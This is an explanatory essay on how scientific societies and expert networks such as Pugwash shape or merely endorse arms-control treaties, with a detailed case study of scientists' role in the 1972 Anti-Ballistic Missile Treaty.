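# When scientific societies shape international technology treaties, and when they only endorse them

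## Scientific societies, treaties and how influence is tested

Scientific societies are lasting associations of experts, such as national academies, professional associations, international unions and standing conferences. Since the Second World War, many of them have tried to shape international agreements on dangerous technologies, such as nuclear and biological weapons, chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and genetic engineering. Only governments can sign treaties, but scientists have technical knowledge that ministers lack and, often, colleagues in hostile countries. Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers in artificial intelligence have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and these meetings have revived an old question about what such efforts achieve.

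Influence is an effect on the content, timing or acceptance of an agreement that would not have occurred without the experts. Endorsement is expert backing that makes a decision look more legitimate without changing it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both involve a conference, a joint statement, a treaty, and later speeches thanking the scientists.

### Kinds of society, and how close they stand to the state

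A national academy elects a country's leading researchers and usually advises its government. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did both and also ran a large network of research institutes. A professional association, such as the Association for Computing Machinery, admits practitioners of a field. An international union, such as the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, joins national bodies within one discipline. Some countries also have an umbrella body for their scientific societies, such as the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which has ties to the government.

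A standing conference exists mainly as a series of meetings. The best known is Pugwash, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. It registered with the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation only in 1991 (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). Diplomats call such meetings "Track II dialogue", meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, or "Track 1.5" if officials also take part.

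A society counts as state-affiliated if it depends on a government or ruling party for its leaders, money or permission to act. An independent body chooses its own leaders and positions and can contradict its government publicly, though it must still obey the law. Most societies fall somewhere between, and it helps to ask who appoints their leaders, who funds them, who decides whether members may travel, and what happens to a member who dissents in public.

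A scientific society can be independent of its government in some ways and dependent in others. The US National Academy of Sciences elects its own members, but federal contracts pay for much of its advisory work. State money funded the Soviet Academy, and its members needed permission to go abroad, but it kept the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov as a member even while the government held him in internal exile. The United States also restricted scientists' travel, and the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952. Kraft and colleagues introduce studies of Pugwash in six countries, including Austria and China. Scientists' freedom to disagree with official nuclear policy varied a good deal among the six.

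Closeness to the state can also help scientists reach political leaders. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, observes that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the Soviet leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for access.

### Where experts can enter treaty-making

A treaty is usually one part of a regime. The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures, written or unwritten, that states accept for an issue. Scholars have argued over whether this definition fits military security, where rivals have little reason to trust one another. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, accepts the view that arms control is an incomplete set of partial regimes.

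Treaty-making has six stages at which experts can enter.

- **Agenda.** Governments come to see a problem that they cannot solve alone. Scientists may have discovered it, or measured how bad it is, or shown that a remedy exists.
- **Negotiation.** Experts sit on delegations, brief them from behind, or meet their opposite numbers in private to try out ideas that no official could safely float.
- **Text.** Drafters need definitions, thresholds and lists. One number in a technical annex can decide which missiles or laboratories a ban covers.
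- **Ratification.** The signed treaty goes home for approval. In the United States it needs two thirds of the Senate, and expert testimony can win or lose votes there.
- **Verification.** This is the technical and legal means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement, from seismometers to inspectors. Some treaties barely have this stage: the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention set up no inspection system.
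- **Review.** The parties meet again, every five years in the case of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ask whether the agreement still works. A scientific assessment, an organised review of evidence written to inform governments, often does its work here, as well as at the agenda stage of the next agreement.

Each stage leaves different evidence. If experts set the agenda, their papers should predate the official ones. If they shaped the text, their wording or numbers should appear in successive drafts. Scientists who became involved only at ratification cannot have originated the treaty, but they may well have saved it, which would still count as influence on its acceptance.

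### Haas and epistemic communities

Most academic work on the subject starts from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas, a political scientist, wanted to know how leaders define their country's interests in a matter they do not understand. His answer was that they often turn to an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

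1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
3. standards of evidence, that is, their own agreed tests for what counts as valid knowledge;
4. a policy aim, which they pursue in the conviction that human welfare will gain from it.

The mechanism begins with uncertainty. A crisis, a failed policy or an alarming scientific report shows leaders that their usual routines no longer work. They may not even know which course would serve their own political interests, so they ask specialists for help. Because raw data would be of little use to a minister, the specialists interpret it, explaining what causes the problem, which countries would lose and which options cannot work. Leaders then use this interpretation to work out the national interest, and sometimes discover interests they had not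 recognised. Meanwhile, members of the community take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. If the same network is active in several capitals, the governments' policies converge and an agreement becomes easier to reach.

A group must meet all four criteria to count as an epistemic community, which excludes many groups loosely called "the experts". Members of a profession share knowledge but not a policy aim. Haas gives the example of economists, who as a whole are a profession, although the Keynesians among them may form an epistemic community. Interest groups have a common aim but no common understanding of cause and effect, and bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Haas also proposes a behavioural test. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies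 undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling regulation, for example, whale biologists were the epistemic community, the whaling industry's managers were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

By this definition, neither a national academy nor a professional association is an epistemic community, because each is too large and too politically mixed. The sociologist Diana Crane, whose findings Haas reports, studied international scientific and professional associations and concluded that political influence came from expert committees, which might or might not belong to an association. Crediting an academy with a treaty therefore leaves open which few people did the work and whether they needed the academy to do it. They may have needed it to issue invitations, vouch for foreign visitors or take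 a paper to a minister.

Haas accepts that international and domestic power limit what any network of experts can achieve, and one contributor to his volume found that expert agreement settled matters only in areas removed from political conflict. His theory concerns the experts' political effect and does not require them to be right. Consensus can even work against a treaty. New knowledge led experts to conclude that cooperating to manage international commodity markets would bring no joint gains, and the attempts at coordination collapsed.

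Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later researchers looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, weaknesses that matter particularly for research on treaties. A single case in which experts were active and a treaty followed cannot show what would have happened without the experts.

### Two rival explanations: bargaining and domestic institutions

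Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, interprets epistemic communities as a form of coalition-building. Their members are "believers" who care less about material gain than about recruiting enough allies to get their policy adopted. They succeed by changing the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party would prefer to no deal.

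In an invented example, two states are negotiating inspections of chemical plants. The first will not accept fewer than ten visits a year, and the second will not accept more than six, so no number satisfies both. Chemists from the two countries then demonstrate a sampling method that makes five visits as effective as ten. The first state lowers its minimum to five, and a treaty with five or six visits becomes possible. The chemists have not settled which number the treaty will set or who will pay the inspectors, which will depend on bargaining strength. If their tests had instead shown that sampling misses half of all violations, the first state would have raised its minimum, making agreement harder.

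Sebenius objects that Haas's approach has almost no theory of bargaining, even though a community can ultimately have influence only through bargaining. He also objects to treating cooperation as a yes-or-no matter, because this hides who gained most and how much more both sides could have gained. Testing influence therefore requires more than checking whether there was a treaty. Experts may have strongly shaped one clause but played no part in the decision to sign, or they may have brought about a treaty whose terms the stronger party then dictated. Sebenius agrees with Haas that perceptions and learning matter in negotiation, but they differ over what a community most needs. For Haas it is authority under uncertainty. Sebenius's reasoning implies that a unanimous and correct group will still fail if it cannot win over the people who hold the vetoes.

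The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen pointed out in 1994 that leaders always have several contradictory ideas in front of them, and that students of expert networks had not explained why one prevails. He argued that domestic institutions determine which ideas enter policymaking and what happens to them afterwards.

His evidence came from the end of the Cold War. American arms controllers, West European peace researchers, and Social Democratic and Labour politicians were in regular contact with scholars and scientists at Soviet institutes. Many in this network promoted "common security", the view that in a nuclear age neither side can be safe unless the other feels safe too. The idea reached Moscow partly through an independent commission under the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, which began work in 1980 and reported in 1982. Its members included Georgii Arbatov, who headed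 the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada. In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told a party congress, in language close to the commission's, that security between the superpowers could only be mutual.

This case is more than an anecdote because the same network promoted the same ideas in three countries, with three different results. In the Soviet Union, common security began to affect policy less than four years after the Palme report. In West Germany this took about ten years, but by the mid-1980s the idea had support from the centre-left to the centre-right. In the United States it remained a minority view. Risse-Kappen explains the difference by two hurdles, getting access to the political system and then building a winning coalition. The Soviet system offered very few points of access, but anyone who reached the top needed hardly any other allies. Access was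 easy in American politics, but holding a coalition together for long was very hard. In West Germany, parties, churches and trade unions moved slowly towards a compromise and then kept to it.

The argument has gaps. Soviet institutions were much the same under Leonid Brezhnev as in Gorbachev's first years, yet under Brezhnev these contacts had almost no effect on policy. Much of their influence therefore depended on a leader willing to listen, as Risse-Kappen acknowledges, while the institutions explain why one such leader was enough. He also considers whether Gorbachev cited Western thinkers merely to dignify views he already held. He replies that Gorbachev had no firm convictions on foreign policy before taking office and later acted on the new ideas, including by making large unilateral troop cuts. This evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much a failing economy would have pushed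 any Soviet leader in the same direction.

### Advice that decides and advice that legitimises

The worry about Gorbachev's motives applies to governments generally. In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) distinguishes three ways organisations use expertise. The use is instrumental when officials draw on research to decide what to do or to do it better. It is legitimising when they consult experts to look competent and deserving of their powers. It is substantiating when they have already chosen a position and want authority behind it in a dispute. Endorsement, as defined earlier, covers the legitimising and substantiating uses.

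Officials seldom announce which use they have in mind, so Boswell lists outward signs that should tell them apart.

| Use of expertise | What the research follows | Decision-makers' interest in it | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The organisation's performance goals | Intensive; they take up the findings | No obvious wish for any |
| Legitimising | Outsiders' ideas of what good research looks like; only a loose fit with policy goals | Slight | Wide |
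| Substantiating | The lines of the political dispute | Some, mainly in findings that help their side | Selective, aimed at the people who matter in the dispute |

Boswell tried the scheme on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated aim of supplying research for better policy. Apart from the handful of officials who ran it, few staff in the responsible department knew of its studies. The network planned to finish a study on the voluntary return of migrants in November 2006, several months after ministers had discussed the subject. A study of reception systems for asylum seekers came out when the relevant directive was already in force. Meanwhile, the Commission was sending out large numbers of brochures about the network. Boswell concludes that the network mainly served to confer legitimacy, and that the Commission later made some use of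 it to support its preferred policies. Her evidence is modest, consisting of nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three observed meetings and a set of documents, and she chose a case in which she expected symbolic use to be likely. But the check on dates applies equally to treaties, because a report that arrives after a decision cannot have shaped it.

Expertise also appeals to politicians because it can deflect blame. Boswell (2020), in *The return of the expert*, written early in the Covid-19 pandemic, describes a government using scientific advice as an insurance policy, so that scientists would be held responsible if things went wrong. Haas had noticed the same temptation in 1992, but he added that experts whom leaders call in for political cover sometimes impose their own views and move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. This complicates any sharp distinction between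 influence and endorsement, because a government's motive for inviting scientists does not show what they went on to accomplish.

### A test in five steps

Haas describes his method for demonstrating influence as straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces their activities, shows their effect on decision-makers at particular moments, identifies credible outcomes that this effect ruled out, and explores other explanations. For treaties, this method can be reduced to five questions.

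1. **What did the government want before the experts became involved?** Without a dated record of the earlier position there is nothing to measure a change against. If the government already wanted the treaty, the experts may still have affected its terms or timing, but they did not create the wish.
2. **Did the experts meet?** The contact may have been a conference, a correspondence or a joint project. This is usually the easiest step to document, and enthusiasts tend to stop here.
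3. **Did their views change?** Someone should have come away believing something new, for instance that a defensive weapon could make an arms race worse. Two delegations that politely read out their governments' positions have met without consequence.
4. **Did the new view reach people with power to decide?** A memorandum to a minister would show this, as would a briefing or the appointment of a participant to the negotiating team.
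5. **Does the outcome differ from what rival causes would have produced anyway?** The researcher has to imagine the same years without the experts, and ask whether money, military balance or public pressure would have led to the same text at about the same time.

A failure at the second, third or fourth question rules out that route to influence, though another may exist. James Voorhees, a historian of unofficial US-Soviet dialogue, distinguishes direct influence on policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably achieved indirect influence and may also have achieved direct influence. Indirect influence is real, but it makes the fourth question much harder to answer, because a climate of opinion doesn't arise on a specific date and isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

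The fifth question is the hardest to answer. Evangelista names several other influences on Soviet-American arms control. The two sides had reached rough parity in strategic weapons. The arms race was expensive, and memories of the Second World War made the fear of nuclear war genuine; both weighed especially on Moscow. Popular movements, mainly in the United States, pressed for restraint. Disputes over Vietnam, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and human rights could hold agreements back. Any of these might explain a treaty, or the lack of one, without any influence from scientists. As one remedy, Haas recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing the same country before, during and after their activity.

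The sources are incomplete and often slanted. Governments still keep many of the relevant papers on nuclear weapons secret. Pugwash was deliberately informal, so it left fewer written records, and people in or close to the movement wrote several of the existing histories. Some hostile accounts slant the other way and treat scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues consider Eastern-bloc attempts to steer these debates well documented, but find their effect on policy far from clear. Claims of manipulation ought to meet the same standard of proof as claims of success.

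### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Evidence on the five questions is rarely conclusive, so it helps to have a disciplined way of adding it up. Bayes' rule gives one. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

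Suppose the claim that scientists changed the content of a hypothetical treaty initially seems as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A historian then finds that scientists from both sides discussed the key clause a few months before it appeared in the official draft. We would expect this if they were the source of the clause, but it might also happen if they were only discussing what everyone else was. If the finding is twice as likely when the scientists had influence as when they had none, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, or about 67%. Next the historian finds a memorandum from the time in which the chief negotiator adopts the scientists' argument and gives it as his reason for changing position. This would be far more surprising if the scientists had no influence, so suppose it is ten times as likely if they did. The odds are now 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about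 95%.

Evidence can also lower the odds of influence. A draft with the same clause might then turn up in the ministry's files, dated before the scientists met. If such a find were twenty times as likely without influence as with it, the odds would fall back to 1 to 1.

The numbers in real cases are judgements, and their second digit is not reliable. The starting odds matter as well. Someone who thinks that experts change only one treaty in ten begins at 1 to 9, and the same discussion and memorandum bring that person to 20 to 9, or 69%. The rule is mainly useful as a reminder that evidence supports the story of influence only if it fits that story better than it fits the alternative. Heads of state sent messages of support to Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev acknowledged its work, and in 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving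 secretary general. Kraft and colleagues take such recognition as a sign that Pugwash mattered politically. It is a weak sign, because statesmen praise scientists who agreed with them all along as well as those who persuaded them, so the ratio is not far above one.

When ratios are multiplied, each new one must take account of the evidence already counted. Three memoirs by people who attended the same meeting and later compared recollections are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If each memoir seems to deserve a ratio of two, treating them as independent moves even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, when the correct probability may be nearer 67%.

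### Why a list of successes misleads

In September 1972 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had before it a draft memorandum on fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista found it among the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading figure in the Academy. The draft credits participants with examining many important proposals, several of which governments later took up and used in working out treaties. Millionshchikov named six agreements that in his view had resulted from Pugwash proposals:

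- the Limited Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Seabed Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from the ocean floor
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- SALT I, the first agreement to limit Soviet and American strategic missiles

Evangelista lists nine arms control agreements up to the end of 1972, and the Biological Weapons Convention brings the total to ten. Millionshchikov claimed a part in six of them.

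The document has some value as evidence. It is an internal draft written soon after the events, and its author had less reason to tailor it to a Western audience than he would a speech. It shows that a senior Soviet scientist thought, or wanted his colleagues to think, that ideas from the conferences had reached the government. But he was reporting to his own institution's governing body on an activity that cost money and needed political permission. An official in that position would probably have drawn up such a list whether Pugwash had shaped the six treaties or only discussed them.

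A larger problem is that the list does not count the proposals governments did not adopt. Suppose, for illustration, that participants had put forward sixty ideas and governments had adopted six. If governments also adopted one in ten comparable ideas from elsewhere, Pugwash made no difference to an idea's chances, but if they adopted only one in fifty, it made a large difference. The list would show the same six successes in either case. The breadth of Pugwash's discussions makes the problem worse, because a conference that discusses most of the arms control agenda for fifteen years will have discussed nearly every treaty before it was signed.

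Historians repeat the error when they study only the famous agreements. They also need to study failures: issues on which scientists met for years without producing a treaty, treaties that governments concluded with little expert involvement, and occasions when scientists endorsed a decision already made. Millionshchikov's six treaties are better read as six claims to examine, each against the earlier government position and other possible causes.

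## Persuading the other government's scientists: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty has the most detailed supporting case of the six treaties that Millionshchikov claimed for Pugwash. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972 as part of SALT I. Anti-ballistic missiles are interceptors that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and the treaty barred each country from using them to defend its whole territory. Each could defend two sites, its capital and a field of intercontinental missiles. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Indispensable Link* describes how later attempts to adapt the treaty failed, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

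Two governments had thus promised to leave most of their own people undefended, an idea that Soviet scientists and ministers had at first rejected. Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists, who then helped to persuade their leaders. The evidence is good for the first step but much weaker for the second.

### How Pugwash began, and who paid for it

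In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had also signed, warning of nuclear war and calling on scientists to confer. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist from Cleveland, offered to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) recounts that Russell's circle found this condition unacceptable. They felt the same about an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the conference held in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957 instead, but the Suez crisis made travel too risky, and they went back to Eaton. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met at the lodge in July 1957.

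Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff also did much of the office work, sometimes through the night, so that participants had a record of each day's discussion the next morning. At the second conference they processed nearly 1,000 pages. The organisers held the July 1959 meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without his help, and Joseph Rotblat later judged it less effective, probably because it lacked proper organisation. A month later they met at Eaton's lodge again.

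But Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and publicised the friendship. In autumn 1960 the three American members of the committee that ran Pugwash announced in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he would fund no more meetings. They feared for their reputations at home. American officials would also have been unlikely to listen to scientists they saw as guests of a Soviet sympathiser.

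The Pugwash conferences met privately once or twice a year, and scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as spokesmen. Neither superpower fully respected this rule. Moscow chose and watched its delegates, while some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House to strengthen their standing with foreign colleagues, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). In the early 1960s, the State Department also barred advisers to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

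### The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group

The most important bilateral contacts developed alongside the main conferences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the academy's archive, gives the history of its Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Two chairmen tried to organise the study in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, took over and obtained money from the Ford Foundation, and Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured that academy's cooperation. The first session was held off the record over two weeks in June 1964, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and covered international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and anti-missile systems.

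Pugwash had made this possible by introducing Soviet and American scientists to one another when, in 1957, they had almost no other place to discuss nuclear policy. By the mid-1960s a few of them knew each other well enough to argue at length, and the two academies issued invitations, received the funding and gave them some protection. This fits Diana Crane's finding that small expert committees matter more than the associations around them.

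Contact was less steady than the list of meetings suggests. When the group met in Moscow in December 1967, Doty opened by regretting that close contact had lapsed for three years. But at the end of the session, an American participant called the small format far more productive than the larger meetings, and Millionshchikov agreed.

### Why a defence could make war more likely

The American case against missile defence started from deterrence. A state will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects a devastating reply, so each side is safest when both have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and strike back. Defences threaten this capability in two ways, both shown in the hypothetical example below.

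States A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. A warhead aimed at an enemy silo has an 80% chance of destroying the missile inside. Each leadership regards 200 warheads on its cities as an intolerable loss. If A fires everything at B's missiles, it destroys 800, and B fires back the remaining 200. A therefore has no reason to attack, and neither does B.

Now each state places 150 interceptors around its cities, leaving its missile fields unprotected. Each interceptor stops one warhead.

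| Warheads landing on a state's cities | If the enemy fires its whole force at them | If the state strikes first and the enemy retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 1,000 | 200 |
| 150 interceptors | 850 | 50 |

The interceptors stop only 15% of a full attack but 75% of a retaliation by a crippled force. The fifty warheads that get through would still be a catastrophe, but they are fewer than either leadership considers intolerable. The argument from crisis stability is that a leader who expects war may then conclude that it is better to strike first, and will know that the other leader can make the same calculation.

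The other danger is an arms race. Suppose that only B builds interceptors. A wants to be sure that 200 warheads would still land after a surprise attack, so it needs 350 missiles to survive. B's 1,000 warheads can destroy 800 missiles, so A expands its force to 1,150. A's planners have cautiously assumed that every interceptor works. If only half do, they stop 75 warheads and 275 get through. A's retaliation would then do more damage than before B built its defence. B also faces 150 additional missiles, which gives it a reason to build more of its own.

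The scientists thought this was already happening. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American minutes of the December meeting in Moscow, records the systems analyst George Rathjens telling the Soviet side that the United States was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defences. He added that it was perhaps overreacting. One side's defences could also lead the other to build its own. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the start of a Soviet system around Moscow among the events that were forcing a decision on whether to build an American one.

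Several Soviet participants saw weaknesses in the theory. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, argued that designers would keep improving the range, accuracy, power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defence. He accepted only that defences might affect the number of missiles. Later events partly supported him, since the Soviet stockpile continued to grow quickly after the treaty removed the supposed incentive in 1972.

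The conclusion also depends on what the interceptors protect and how many missiles there are. If they guard missile silos, more of the force survives a first strike, which strengthens deterrence. Doty therefore thought such defences might deserve separate treatment, though Rathjens doubted anyone could reliably tell them from defences of a wider area. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, conceded that a defence would be reassuring in a world without offensive missiles, because it could deal with the few that a cheat might build in secret. But he thought it would be extremely unsettling if each side had a small deterrent force.

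### Where the idea came from

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* traces this argument to a national epistemic community in the United States, not to Pugwash. The community included both physicists who advised the government and strategists from institutions such as the RAND Corporation, a research body close to the US Air Force. The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the theory in 1961. Wiesner had reached the argument separately, as staff director of a government study of civil and military defence in the 1950s. He concluded that no American effort could protect the population as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match it.

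Adler describes the spread of the idea as a kind of evolution. The experts produced it, the American government selected it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and became the starting point for the ABM regime. The expert community was a group of factions that disagreed on much but shared rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. On this account, experts need much less unity than Haas's four criteria might suggest.

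Adler and Evangelista agree on where the argument originated but emphasise different stages of its spread. In Adler's account, the decisive moment is its adoption in Washington. But once the American government had adopted the argument, its diplomats could make it too, which raises the question of what the scientists added. Some of the scientists and officials were also the same people. Doty told his Soviet colleagues in December 1967 that his group's views were close to the administration's, though its members spoke as individuals.

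### What changed among the Soviet scientists

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American engineer Jack Ruina argued for a ban on missile defences. Millionshchikov recalled nearly four years later that the Soviet delegates had opposed the proposal and had not even thought it necessary to analyse it. He said Soviet memories of the Second World War were too vivid for them to consider banning defences while leaving offensive weapons alone.

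According to Evangelista, Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal talks. The evidence comes mainly from two American scientists who met him before and after. They were well placed to notice a change, but they belonged to the side trying to persuade him, and people tend to remember their arguments as having worked. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist active in arms control, goes further in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*. He credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government after the 1964 talks.

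The minutes from December 1967 only partly support the story that the Americans converted the Soviet scientists. Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with a shift in the American position, because his guests were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. He did not say that they had convinced him. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, also called this willingness new. The Americans confirmed the change in their own discussion paper. They wrote that in earlier meetings they had proposed banning defences, while the Soviet side had preferred to limit both kinds of weapon, and that they now agreed that limiting both was the practical problem.

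Millionshchikov may have chosen his words for the officials who sat silently in the back row. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among them a colonel general responsible for arms control, a deputy chairman of the commission that oversaw the arms industry and a KGB colonel. It would have been unwise to say in front of them that foreigners had changed his mind about the defence of Moscow.

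His agenda is better evidence of a change in the Soviet position than his compliments are. He proposed discussing how to reduce ABM systems and keep them "thin", meaning too small to stop a major attack, and said yes when Wiesner asked whether he really meant this. The Soviet delegation had seen no point in analysing limits in 1964 and was now offering to discuss them. The change is well documented, although the Soviet side got something in return. SALT I would also cover both kinds of weapon, pairing the ABM Treaty with an agreement on offensive missiles.

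It is less certain that the change required meetings. Soviet scientists could read the American debate in journals, and Evangelista found some who turned against missile defence partly through such reading, without attending Pugwash, but they seem to have been unusually independent. The American articles mostly discussed American interests. In meetings, Ruina or Doty could explain why limits would serve the Soviet Union and answer objections, year after year, from people who had come to trust them. The meetings therefore probably persuaded scientists whom reading alone would not have.

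The trust did not extend to military facts. In 1967, Rathjens asked whether a Soviet defensive line near Tallinn was meant to stop bombers or missiles, and what a new type of orbital missile was for. He pleaded for more information about Soviet objectives and got very little. There is also no sign that the two governments used the conferences to exchange their plans for missile defence. Kubbig (1998) also finds that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limits.

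### Did the argument reach the Kremlin?

A small circle around Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, decided Soviet policy on arms talks. Scientists in Pugwash could reach this circle through personal and institutional connections, and Evangelista argues that they did so at important moments. At a 1967 conference, for example, a leading Soviet scientist supported limiting missile defences, while a military official from the same delegation opposed it. Political leaders noticed the disagreement.

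The December meeting is firmer evidence of a channel between the American scientists and the Soviet government. Besides the silent officials, the Soviet delegation included Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineering expert and lieutenant general whose post as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission gave him access to the weapons industry. He questioned the Americans closely about their reasoning and later sat on the Soviet delegation to the SALT negotiations. So he had heard the stability argument from its American proponents two years before he had to negotiate about it. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy, gave the visitors lunch and later argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces.

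None of this shows what Brezhnev or Kosygin heard from the scientists, or whether it affected them. Few records of direct appeals to the leaders have been found. Secrecy may explain this, but some surviving documents suggest that there were few appeals to record. Millionshchikov said in December 1967 that it would be premature to take the Americans' questions to the government. He explained that if he recommended them to a leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. He may have been more active than he admitted, but his account implies that almost four years after Udaipur he had not yet made the case to the leadership.

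The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov told the group more bluntly that not one Pugwash proposal had been implemented, and gave the complete test ban and the non-proliferation treaty as examples. He was urging his colleagues to try harder, so he had a reason to exaggerate, as did Millionshchikov when he claimed six treaties for Pugwash five years later.

Soviet officials eventually defended the limits, in public and in private, with arguments about strategic stability. This shows that they understood the American theory, but it is weaker evidence that they believed it, because negotiators often adopt the other side's vocabulary to make an offer more welcome.

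### Would Moscow have agreed anyway?

American officials also made the argument to the Soviet government, starting at least as early as the scientists. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He suggested that both countries renounce large ABM systems, according to Dobrynin's memoirs as quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). Foster put the cost of such a system at $15 billion to $20 billion or more. Cost was a good point to raise with a government that wanted to save money. A U.S. Department of State history cites a CIA report from the same month in which analysts assumed that Moscow would try to hold down military spending.

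The official argument did not persuade Kosygin quickly. British ministers put a version of it to him in London in February 1967. He replied that his government had taken no final decision, but he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967). He was objecting to the idea that a country should forgo defences because offensive weapons were cheaper. In June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara lectured him over lunch on why defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) records that President Johnson used the same summit to press for official talks, reminding Kosygin that he had already said he was prepared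 to hold them.

Kosygin's reaction counts against both explanations, since neither McNamara's officials nor the scientists had won him over by the middle of 1967. It does suggest that the scientists could add credibility. A Soviet leader had good reason to distrust an American defence secretary who advised him to leave Moscow undefended, but less reason to distrust the same advice from a vice-president of his own Academy.

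But the scientists were also working alongside the American government. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), some of them met officials in Washington three weeks before the Moscow meeting, and nearly all the Russia specialists there thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet side to official talks. In Moscow, Doty and Wiesner duly urged such talks. The Soviet government agreed to them in mid-1968, and they began in late 1969. Historians cannot neatly divide the credit between the scientists and the American government, because both were urging the same talks at the same time.

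Soviet leaders may also have lost faith in the technology. If their advisers had told them by about 1970 that no defence could stop a serious American attack, they gave up very little by signing. They could even keep the system around Moscow, with 100 interceptors. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes American plans to destroy that system at the start of a nuclear war, but the system could not protect the country. Evangelista thinks that considerable optimism about missile defence survived in Moscow, in which case the leaders needed a reason to forgo it. The available evidence does not show which account is right.

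Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control agreement of some kind. Millionshchikov had said in 1967 that he could not imagine one while the Vietnam War continued, but Brezhnev signed one with President Nixon in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour. A leader so eager for a deal might have accepted limits on defences without caring about the theory behind them. This explanation works best combined with doubts about the technology, because even an eager leader would have hesitated to give up a weapon he expected to work.

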